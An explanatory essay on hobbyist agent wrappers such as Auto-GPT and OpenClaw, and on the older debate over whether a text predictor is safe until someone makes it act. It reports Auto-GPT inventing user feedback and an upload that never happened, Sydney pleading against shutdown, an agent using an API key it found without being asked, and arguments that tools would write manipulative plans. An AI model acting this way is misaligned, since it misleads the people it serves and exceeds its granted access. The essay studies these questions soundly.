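# Hobbyist Agent Wrappers: Who Turns Language Models into Autonomous Agents, What the Wrapper Adds, and Who Can Govern It

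## What agent wrappers are and how hobbyists spread them

An agent wrapper is a program that connects a language model to other software, so that the text the model produces can set off actions such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces more text. The wrapper sends it a goal, carries out any action specified in the reply, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model for another reply. Companies now sell products that work this way. But individuals who put their code online for free created both the wrappers that first caught the public's attention, in spring 2023, and OpenClaw, the one that drew the most attention in 2026.

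Hobbyists have been turning language models into agents for more than three years. Their record matters for AI safety because a common reassurance is that a system that only predicts text can do nothing in the world until somebody deliberately makes it act. The record helps show how much work that step takes and who does it.

Auto-GPT was one of the first of these programs. In spring 2023 a reviewer at Tom's Hardware, a technology site, asked it for a three-page website for Geek-in-Chief Designs, a made-up web design firm. The reviewer typed in a name, a role and some goals: write a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy saying that the firm collects no user data, save all three as HTML files, then stop. The job took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. At each step Auto-GPT printed a thought, some reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work, then waited for the reviewer to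 type "y" before going on. (Typing "y -100" would have approved the next hundred steps in advance.) It proposed looking at competitors' websites for ideas and starting a second agent to write the files. It produced the three HTML files, but the design was poor, the home page advertised an experienced team that the reviewer had not mentioned, and the privacy policy, contrary to the reviewer's instructions, said the firm might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour.

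The words in that session came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. A language model is a predictor, meaning that it outputs a prediction of the next piece of text and does not act on it. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A base model asked to design a website may well continue with a second request, or with a forum thread about web designers, because both are plausible continuations. Developers usually train the model further on requests and good answers to them, which produces an instruction-following model. It is still a predictor, but the text it predicts is a helpful reply. An agent's underlying model, the one the wrapper calls, is usually an instruction-following model.

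Auto-GPT was the wrapper (some writers say "scaffold" or "harness"). It was a Python program that ran on the reviewer's own computer and contained no model. It searched the model's replies for commands in a fixed format, like the "start_agent" command in one of the plans. Such a command is a tool call, which the wrapper carries out by running a program, opening a page or sending a message. An agent is a model and wrapper that together pursue a goal through repeated actions.

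A model can write about an action, but the action happens only if the wrapper has code to carry it out. In the website session, the text mentioned uploading the finished pages to a web server. As far as the reviewer knew, Auto-GPT had no function for uploading files, and it had no login for any server, so nothing was uploaded. The next step still referred to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer".

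Auto-GPT used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which is paid access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the model did not run on the reviewer's machine either. Each request cost a fraction of a penny. The alternative is a model with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), an early news report on these programs, quotes the investor Nathan Benaich saying that agents might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4 then was. Agents now do run on such models, and whether the model is hosted by its developer or downloaded matters a good deal for who can switch an agent off.

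Four parties were involved in that session, and the same four appear in almost every case since. The model developer, here OpenAI, trains the underlying model. The wrapper author, here Toran Bruce Richards for Auto-GPT, writes or maintains the wrapper and publishes it. The operator, here the reviewer, runs the agent, gives it its goal and grants it accounts and permissions. The platform is the site or service where the agent acts, such as the search engine it queried or the web host it would have uploaded to if it could. Some companies now fill several of these roles.

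An agent's ability, meaning how often it succeeds at a given task, is different from its autonomy, meaning how much it may do, and for how long, without a person approving or starting it. Typing "y -100" would have increased Auto-GPT's autonomy but not its ability.

### From research prompts to Auto-GPT

People had been getting language models to use tools for a couple of years before Auto-GPT's release. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay published in the weeks after that release, traces this to 2021, when the programmer Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 operating a Chrome browser to buy AirPods. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and answered questions with references.

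ReAct, a 2022 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, introduced a way of writing prompts in which the model alternates between writing a line of reasoning and choosing an action. A small program pastes in the result of each action before the next line of reasoning. According to Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023), the researchers found that the model made fewer things up when answering questions if it could use a simple Wikipedia lookup. Toolformer, a 2023 paper by Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta, instead trained the model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine, a translator or a calendar.

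Toolformer requires retraining a model, but anyone with an API key could use ReAct in 2023 because it requires only prompting. Latent Space noted that Toolformer's approach had proved less popular. LangChain, Harrison Chase's open-source library, packaged the prompting approach so that programmers could plug in whatever tools they had. Konwinski quotes Chase calling LangChain's agents "NOT a new idea, just a reframing".

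AI companies, as well as hobbyists, gave language models ways to act. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT call services from companies such as Slack and Zapier and act on the user's behalf. People on a waiting list got access first.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub, and on 2 April Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI. Neither project involved training a model or any new machine learning. Latent Space described them as applying existing models and prompt patterns "in an infinite loop". BabyAGI started with fewer than 150 lines of code, while Auto-GPT had grown to 7,300 within about two weeks. Richards's first demonstration was an AI that would run businesses with "the sole goal of increasing your net worth", and Nakajima had set out to see whether GPT-4 could run a start-up without a human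 founder.

The first version of BabyAGI, one of the two programs that set off the craze, does not fit the definitions above neatly, because it produced only text and did not act. Its documentation, which Konwinski copied out, describes a loop that takes the first task off a list, sends it to the model, stores the answer, asks for new tasks based on that answer, and reorders the list. Kahn reports that other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon made versions that did things on the internet. These versions appeared within about two weeks.

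According to Latent Space, Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub and a top trend on Twitter, well ahead of every other open-source AI project. The researcher Andrej Karpathy called such programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Users posted videos of agents finding sales leads, researching products and debugging software. Kahn thought the free scripts might threaten well-funded start-ups working on commercial assistants, including Adept, which had raised $415 million.

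The reviewer at Tom's Hardware could not find a practical task that either Auto-GPT or BabyAGI did well. While writing a tutorial on the Windows 11 Start menu, Auto-GPT printed that it would try the draft on a sample group of users, and about ten seconds later it printed that it had refined the text in response to their feedback, although there were no users. BabyAGI, given the job of writing five tutorials, wrote one, then replaced its whole task list and started over. It ran without pausing for approval between steps until the reviewer pressed Ctrl+C. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an accidental large bill from OpenAI.

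One reviewer's handful of tasks is weak evidence, but it seems better than the videos, since people post the runs that worked. The reviewer's diagnosis has held up well. Auto-GPT was only chaining together answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the agents would improve if the models did.

### Coding agents, then OpenClaw

Models improved in 2024 and 2025, and attention moved to agents that write software. Cognition, a start-up, announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex command-line tool in April. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the wrapper as well as training the model. Code suits agents because an agent can run what it has written, see the error message and try again. Nakajima archived the original 2023 BabyAGI, and Richards's company turned Auto-GPT, also released in 2023, into a platform for assembling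 agents from ready-made blocks.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, saw coding agents improve quickly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he describes trying to get an agent to convert part of one of his projects into another programming language. Every automated attempt failed. Four or five months later, he tried again with a single prompt, using Codex and a more obscure language. Codex ran for about six hours and, he says, "basically got it right".

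Steinberger had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025 and had assumed that the big AI laboratories would build one. By November they hadn't, so he built a prototype himself in about an hour. It started Claude Code with each incoming WhatsApp message as the prompt, then sent the text that came back to WhatsApp. Steinberger was wrapping an existing agent rather than a bare language model. Anthropic had already built the part that ran commands and edited files, so he only had to add the part that relayed messages.

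Steinberger soon found that his agent could already do things he hadn't written code for. On a trip to Marrakesh he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, which the program had no code to handle, and it answered anyway. As Steinberger retells it, the agent reported that it had received a file with no extension, worked out from the first bytes that it was audio, converted it, found a key for OpenAI's API on his computer and sent the audio off for transcription. This is a founder's anecdote that nobody else checked, but it is consistent with what other early users reported. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes forwarding some voice memos to a newly installed agent, which downloaded and installed transcription software and saved the transcripts to the desktop. Béchard then told it to set up whatever it needed to make a telephone call, and the phone rang when the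 article was nearly done.

The project started as Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay, and by January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. In the post announcing the name OpenClaw, Steinberger says that Anthropic's lawyers "politely asked us to reconsider". The project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. By then it was no longer tied to Claude Code. Operators could choose a model from any of several developers and talk to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and other chat services.

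On 15 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on running costs, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also approached him, and that OpenClaw would pass to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support.

The following month, OpenClaw became a craze in China. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. The title is Chinese slang for running an OpenClaw agent, a reference to the software's red lobster logo. The big cloud providers all offered OpenClaw or a spin-off, and Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot released similar agents of their own. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan (about $730,000) for OpenClaw-based breakthroughs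 in robotics and industry, even as the central government warned its own agencies against using the software.

OpenClaw had very little support for a project of its size. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, found that volunteers were still managing it and trying to decide whether it should remain an experiment or become something companies could rely on. In July, OpenClaw more or less settled the question by announcing a non-profit foundation with ten named staff, the project's first full-time team. Microsoft had built a product, Scout, on OpenClaw's code, and Nvidia had released a package that installs OpenClaw together with open-weights models. The foundation's largest donor was the University of Michigan, and OpenAI was also a major donor. The foundation describes OpenClaw as independent, but Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions and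 works for OpenAI, so the wrapper's author and the model developer are less clearly separate than they were in Richards's case.

Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. According to OpenClaw, 933 contributors worked on it, 569 of them for the first time, and it contained about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Much of the effort went into making installation easier. The new setup looks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a model running on the user's own computer, and the user then configures the rest by talking with the agent.

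By then the excitement had faded somewhat. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) attributes this to OpenClaw's success, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had absorbed its design into their own products, such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. Those who stayed with OpenClaw seemed to use it for narrow chores like watching an inbox, scanning a home network or comparing flights. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the most popular comment on the release was a question about who still used it.

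Some of them had gone to other free wrappers. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, also runs on the operator's own machine and works with any model. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) reports that it grew from about 6,000 GitHub stars to 243,000 in six months. These figures call for some caution because ClawBeat is a machine-written digest and its source was a Medium post. ZeroClaw is smaller, a single program file with built-in sandboxing, which limits what the agent can access. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* lists it with 32,933 stars.

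OpenClaw was still active at the end of 2026. The documentation accompanying *v2026.10.1* (2026), an October release, includes instructions for switching from Hermes, which suggests that the maintainers take the competition seriously. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) points to an anniversary interview with the project's chief architect, Vincent Koc, and describes him as "wooing the enterprise".

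### Stars, downloads and users

Most of the numbers people quote about these projects are GitHub stars. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a free account can add by clicking a button, without installing or reading the program. OpenClaw has a fairly good series of star counts, drawn from the project itself, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), and two fan bulletins with nearly identical names, the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) and the Openclaw Newsletter (2026). Willison's post also dates the first code to 25 November 2025. The last row comes from ClawBeat and is the weakest.

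| Date in 2026 | Stars | Contributors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | over 100,000 | not given | OpenClaw |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 600 | Willison |
| Early March | 250,829 | 1,075 | OpenClaw Newsletter |
| 2 June | 376,147 | 2,472 | Openclaw Newsletter |
| 8 September | about 389,000 | not given | ClawBeat |

OpenClaw gained some 125,000 stars between early March and early June but only about 13,000 in the next three months, when contributors made half of all the code changes in the project's history. Its stars therefore seem to reflect how many people had just heard of it, much more than how much people worked on it or used it.

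Figures for actual use are harder to find, and they vary widely. In early March, one issue of the OpenClaw Newsletter reported 1.5 million downloads a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and 4,425 installs in thirty days through Homebrew, a tool that many Mac users have for installing software. The weekly rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The Homebrew count misses most users because Homebrew is one of several ways to install the program. The npm count overstates use because it includes automated test servers and every update. OpenClaw says that it shipped 106 releases in its first 230 days, so a machine that installed every one would have downloaded the program about three times a week.

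The boldest claim is in the foundation's announcement, where OpenClaw reports "4.5 million new claws being born every week" without defining a claw. If each one were a new person, that would be 234 million people a year, which is hard to reconcile with people on a forum asking who still uses OpenClaw. The number probably counts downloads, or newly created agents, of which one operator may have many.

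Perhaps nobody can tell how many people gave an agent a task last week, because OpenClaw runs on its operators' own computers and agents don't all have to pass through a central service. Model developers can presumably see some of the traffic that reaches their APIs, but none from agents that run on open-weight models.

### How far "hobbyist" fits

The three best-known wrapper authors all had experience in technology, and two were professional software developers. According to Kahn, Richards was the founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that applies techniques from video games to other fields. Steinberger spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, software for displaying PDF files that runs on more than a billion devices, and Roytburg mentions a reported exit of €100 million in 2023. Such a sum would cover his hobby's losses of $10,000 a month, which few people could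 afford.

Nakajima comes closest to being a hobbyist in the ordinary sense. He was a partner at a small venture capital firm in Seattle, told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and not a software developer, and was new to GitHub. He was surprised when other people started running his code. Latent Space described a similar pattern across the field and asked, half in jest, whether open-source experience was worth anything, since all the winners seemed to be new to open source.

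So "hobbyist" describes the circumstances better than the people. Each of the three built his wrapper because he wanted to, without an employer or customer asking for it, and gave it away. Those circumstances can change quickly. Steinberger went from a one-hour prototype to a job at OpenAI in under three months. The term also doesn't fit every wrapper, since a company created Hermes Agent.

Agents now write much of the code. Steinberger told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he ran between four and ten of them at once while building OpenClaw, and the project logged about 6,600 code changes from him in January 2026. At least one contributor is itself an agent. *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026) is a blog post by an OpenClaw agent that Ben Welsh operates on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. It announces that OpenClaw's maintainers had accepted the agent's first change to OpenClaw's code, a fix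 for long names that spilled into the next column of a settings page. Four more changes were waiting for review.

Even so, only a small minority of the people who use or follow wrappers write them. In a talk quoted by The AI Corner, Steinberger says that in eight months more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change to OpenClaw, and almost 3,000 had code in it. That many code contributors is huge for an open-source project, but it is less than one for every hundred people who had starred it. The foundation says that many OpenClaw users had never written code. In February 2026 a company called AI.com was already promising a version that needed no technical skill, though Willison thought it was vaporware.

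The queue in Shenzhen shows how far apart the two groups can be. Gordon describes students, retirees and office workers waiting for someone else to install the agent on their laptops. They had not written the wrapper, but by that evening they would be operators, with an agent that could read their email. Elsewhere in China, engineers were charging 500 yuan, about $72, to install it in person, and they charged again to remove it if the customer changed their mind.

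## The argument that a predictor is safe until someone makes it act

The reassurance about predictors combines several claims, and some of them could be false while the others are true. Written out, they are:

1. A predictor does not itself act on goals.
2. Making it act takes a separate step.
3. People take that step deliberately, so it is possible to identify who took it.
4. It is possible to persuade those people not to take it, or to prevent them.

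If the claims about the predictor are true, a model is harmless while it sits on a server. But if a hundred thousand people have access to that server and any of them might turn the model into an agent, the world is safe only if the claims about people are also true.

The argument goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He had written a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that studied how to make a superintelligent AI safe. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the part about tools and agents. Karnofsky described each as a program with two lines of instructions:

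- **Tool:** (1) "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P", using the data it already has. (2) "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including the likely results of A and the alternatives to it.
- **Agent:** (1) Make the same calculation. (2) "Execute Action A."

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought programmers could nearly always choose whether a program displays its best option, as a tool does, or carries it out, as an agent does. A tool with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human ability or better at every kind of thinking, would then, in his view, be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. He considered it "a category error" to describe such a tool as wanting something.

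Karnofsky made the claims about people in reply to an objection he had heard, that rival teams would build agents anyway in a race for power. He said that, by conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before you are very sure that it will help. He argued that anyone who did so would be deliberately ignoring that wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was security measures to stop them.

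A language model does even less than Karnofsky's tool. It has no parameter P, and it compares possible actions only if the text it is predicting includes such a comparison. The argument therefore seems stronger for predictors than for the programs he had in mind.

### Plans that work through their readers

A predictor that can't act can still write things that people act on. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what would happen if somebody asked a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. In the hopeful version, the tool lists killing everyone and curing all diseases as options, and the reader picks the cure. But Armstrong thought that a real plan would consist of things like emails, research grants and long strings of commands, and that nobody could judge it without relying on the tool's summary.

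Whoever builds the tool then has to define a good summary. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as a cure, might rank first. Readers would also abandon a plan that was visibly going wrong, so a search for plans that succeed would favour those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) takes this further by arguing that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of the available resources, the most powerful of which is the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A less explicit plan could lead people to consult the tool so often that they were carrying out its decisions.

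Some readers of *Tools want to become agents* were not convinced. One pointed out that if you ask Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't send you to Timbuktu. Another comment said that the argument worked in a toy example, but that finding out how far it applied to real systems would be "a much longer project". A commenter on *Tools versus agents* raised a more central objection, which was that a program can report the plans that would score highest if somebody carried them out, without choosing what to report for its effect on the reader. Armstrong's argument assumes that the program does choose its output for that effect.

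A base model doesn't seem to be such a program. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and that training doesn't depend on what a reader does afterwards. Instruction-following models are less clear-cut, because developers usually train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Armstrong had warned that judging a tool's answers by how people react to them could lead the tool to produce manipulative plans. Readers' reactions have had some influence on what these models write, though learning to please raters is far from plotting to become an agent.

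Another problem is that a predictor may imitate an agent, since people, who have goals, wrote much of the text that models learn from. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern discusses whether a tool's internal planning could itself become dangerous. In a note added later, Gwern says that this seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the part of an agent.

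Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defended large predictors in 2023 and compared a model such as GPT-3.5 to a forklift for intelligence. About 99.9% of the computing power goes into training the predictor on a fixed body of text, and a light adapter then turns it into a chatbot. Barak did not deny that people would build agents or that agents would be useful. He expected the predictor to supply most of the intelligence in them, because training on fixed data turns computing power into intelligence so efficiently. One reader doubted that the predictor and the agent would stay so separate, because a system that has learned to predict what agents do over long periods will also have learned how agents get what they want.

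Barak's account describes Auto-GPT almost perfectly, because all of its reasoning came from GPT-4. The account is less accurate for current models, which developers train heavily to use tools and complete long tasks.

The claim that a predictor doesn't act on goals looks right for base models and roughly right for the chatbots of 2023. Someone could still use such a system to do harm, and Karnofsky never assumed otherwise. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute, he wrote that he would be "more worried about a human using it to gain control of the world".

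### The step from tool to agent

The emails also contain an early description of a wrapper. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that computes a prediction and prints it. Tallinn pointed out that somebody could connect a "trivial 'master' program" to it, which would repeatedly query the predictor for the best data to send over the internet in pursuit of some goal. His example was minimising the oxygen in the atmosphere.

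When Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add such a loop, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". He was unsure how much a program that can only send data could achieve compared with a well-funded human who has a body. He mostly relied on people's good sense. Google Maps won't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

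That was in 2011, when Google was already testing self-driving cars. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that AI programmers were generally keener on self-driving cars than on better maps. He also thought Karnofsky was wrong to say that most software only makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without consulting the user, cars change the fuel mix without consulting the driver, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People notice the software that consults them, but it is a small part of all software, because consulting a person is often too slow or adds too little.

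Yudkowsky's other main objection was that a safe tool would be about as hard to build as a safe agent. Written as mathematics, the simple phrase "just show people the plan" becomes something like choosing explanations so that the user's beliefs match reality, which already involves modelling the user and acting on the user's mind. He counted four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody knew how to build: the parts that would understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, search for good plans, and explain those plans.

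The explanation of a plan could be too long for a person to check. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommending a pawn move. The full answer to "Why?" would be a tree of billions of positions. A person who can't check a plan has to take it on trust, and then separating recommending from acting adds little safety. Yudkowsky did not deny that there was some difference in safety, but he thought it was smaller than it sounds in English.

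Gwern's objection is economic. Even if a tool is safe, people want results rather than advice. They want to arrive somewhere without driving, and a trader wants profit more than a tip about which share to buy. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can run. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

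As the model gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to check it. The check is 10% of the total time, so removing it would save little. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes the task in 5.4 seconds, and the check takes up 92% of the total time.

Human involvement can also reduce accuracy. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

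Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think. An agent could always match a tool by declining to act, and it would do better where actions help. The evidence over the past decade has been mixed. GPT-4 became the most capable language model of its time mainly by predicting text, as Barak's forklift analogy would suggest. But ReAct's Wikipedia lookups and the coding agents that test their own programs show that models do better when they can act. The economic argument depends on much weaker assumptions, and the rush to build agents in 2023 fits it well.

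By 2016, Karnofsky had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously, as he announced that year in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. One was the progress of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. Karnofsky thought it might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. In that case, nobody would need a separate step to turn a tool into an agent, and building a tool would take extra work. He had also expected AI researchers to use his distinction between tools and agents to dismiss the risks, and had noticed that they weren't doing so.

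He didn't abandon the tool approach altogether, and large language models later made it relevant again, because they were predictors first and people then turned them into agents. Turning a model into an agent was a separate step in 2023, but it is unclear how large that step is and whether it still exists for the newest models.

### What would make the step less than deliberate

Karnofsky assumed that turning a tool into an agent would be somebody's decision. This would be false if people took the step without knowing it, for example by accepting an update that let a model act on their accounts, or if an agent set up another agent without anyone asking for one. Tallinn allowed for an accident, saying in Karnofsky and Tallinn that somebody might connect the master program "either knowingly or as a result of some bug".

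A tool could also become an agent through so many small changes that nobody ever decides to make it one. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post asked how to stop people making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Karnofsky had proposed something similar in *Objection 2*, where he suggests that a tool could begin by asking permission to collect data, and that programmers could drop steps of human review once it was clear that the process worked. Each change would be deliberate, but it might be hard to identify the person who made the tool an agent.

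### Many people, each unlikely to do it

If one company had the only predictor, preventing the step would mean persuading or policing that company. It is a different problem when many people have access. Suppose that each of N people independently takes the step with probability p. The chance that a given person doesn't is 1 − p, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one person does is

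1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.0001 and N is 100,000, the probability that at least one person takes the step is about 0.99995. The average number of people who take it is N times p, which is ten.

| Chance that each person takes the step | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

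Persuasion would have to stop almost every would-be builder to make much difference. Dissuading nine in ten would lower the chance in the last column from near certainty to 63%, and getting it below 10% would require dissuading 99 in every 100. A hundred thousand would-be builders is a plausible number, since OpenClaw had passed that many GitHub stars by the end of January 2026.

The assumption that people act independently leaves out barriers that affect everyone at once, such as a developer withdrawing a model or a model being too weak to be worth wrapping. Suppose there is an even chance that some such barrier stops everyone, and that otherwise each person's chance of taking the step doubles to one in five thousand. The average chance per person is still one in ten thousand, but the chance that somebody takes the step falls from 99.995% to about 50%. Shared barriers can therefore lower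 the chance that anyone takes the step in a way that persuading people one at a time cannot, and model developers and platforms control some of these barriers.

People also copy each other. Once one person publishes a wrapper, everybody else can download it, and their chance of taking the step is no longer one in ten thousand. The formula doesn't account for this copying. It also treats a single weak agent on somebody's laptop the same as a million good ones, though the damage presumably depends on how many agents there are and what they can do.

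The people who take the step don't have to be greedy, as Karnofsky expected them to be. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the reason in a 2016 paper on the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when any one member of a well-meaning group can do something that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. Anyone whose estimate comes out positive goes ahead, so the most over-optimistic member decides for the whole group.

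For example, suppose an action would be harmful, but one person in 44 would mistake it for a good idea. One person acting alone would probably judge it correctly. In a group of a hundred people who judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 90%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position should defer more to the group's judgement. But they can only do that if they realise they are in a group, and Nakajima probably didn't, since he was surprised that anybody else ran BabyAGI.

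Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) argues against giving up on abstention. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Byrnes was replying to the claim, which he took from Gwern, that agreeing never to build agents is too hard a coordination problem for society to solve. He started from the assumption that somebody had solved the technical problem of making an oracle honest, and gave five reasons why oracles could still be worth having:

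- If an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, or how to build a safe agent.
- However safe an AI is, somebody will be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one. People have to solve the coordination problem at some point, and they might as well do it while they only have oracles.
- Turning an oracle into an uncontrolled agent should be harder than removing the restraints from a cautious agent. A rogue employee could just delete the code that makes the agent ask for permission.
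- "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a clear rule that outsiders might be able to check. It would be much harder to write a rule about how cautious an agent has to be.
- Perhaps the arrangement only has to last until AI makes today's thinking obsolete. Byrnes called this a cop-out but thought that there was a kernel of truth in it.

The point about having to coordinate eventually seems strong, and wrappers don't undermine it. The point about barriers has held up poorly, at least for language models. Byrnes thought the barrier between an oracle and an agent was "probably not that high", and BabyAGI's short script needed only small additions before it could act.

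The rule about pixels also depends on a person looking at the screen. An API sends a model's answer to another program, which may not show it to anyone, so a developer that sells API access has broken the rule before any hobbyist gets involved. A commenter asked Byrnes whether an assistant like Siri would count as an agent if it could call a hospital. He said it would, and that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection.

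Another commenter doubted that powerful organisations would respect any such line. The commenter argued that a company that had profited from each upgrade to its AI would insist that the next one was still within the rules, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes marked his post as low confidence from the start, and in 2022 he added a note saying that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

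### Verdicts after Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT led several people to revisit the debate. In *On AutoGPT* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the best plan would have been for AIs not to be agents, but that this would work only if people didn't deliberately turn them into agents. He wrote that "we've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that", and that it hadn't gone well.

This is good evidence against relying on restraint, but it doesn't show that prevention fails, because nobody had tried very hard to prevent anything. OpenAI was selling API access and had just announced its own plugins.

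In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), posted nine days after Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, Ben West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which side of the tool-versus-agent debate had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been "fairly wrong" and was tempted to call it a draw. Language models were much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, but also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised Addison because he had expected such general ability to require agency. Another commenter objected that the models were predicting humans, who are pretty agentic, and mentioned Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had tried to talk people out of shutting it down.

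Daniel Kokotajlo thought it was already clear that the world was heading towards agents unless people coordinated to avoid them. Unless people deliberately slowed down, he said, he would be very surprised if in five years the most advanced systems were "still basically autocomplete", could not take long series of actions without a person, and could not learn as they went along. The five years end in April 2028, but he was right about long series of actions. Coding agents now work for hours without anybody stepping in, as Codex did for Steinberger.

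A commenter called RobertM thought the distinction had never mattered much, because an AI that can write plans good enough to change the world in specific ways is dangerous whether or not its developer lets it act. If the developer doesn't, RobertM wrote, the internet had shown that "the people will do it themselves, and quickly, too".

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* were somewhat kinder to Karnofsky. One credited him with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. That seems the fairest verdict, since Karnofsky was right about what developers would build first but people turned it into agents sooner than he expected.

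Another worry was that a better wrapper might suddenly let models carry out long plans. GPT-4 was already better than people at many quick tasks but bad at long plans, and some LessWrong writers called this gap between what models knew and what they could carry out an "agency overhang". If a wrapper closed the gap, safety tests on the model alone would miss what the model could do inside the wrapper. One proposed remedy was to stop training more powerful models and study agents built on weak ones, such as GPT-3, until researchers understood those agents.

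Mowshowitz had the same worry but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about hobbyists. He thought people were certain to build agents, and he preferred that they start while the models were weak, so that agents would improve gradually and there would be warnings along the way. Events have more closely matched what he wanted. There was no general pause in training, wrappers and models improved together, and agents improved gradually from Auto-GPT to those of 2024 and 2025. This doesn't show that his plan worked, because it also depended on somebody responding to the warnings.

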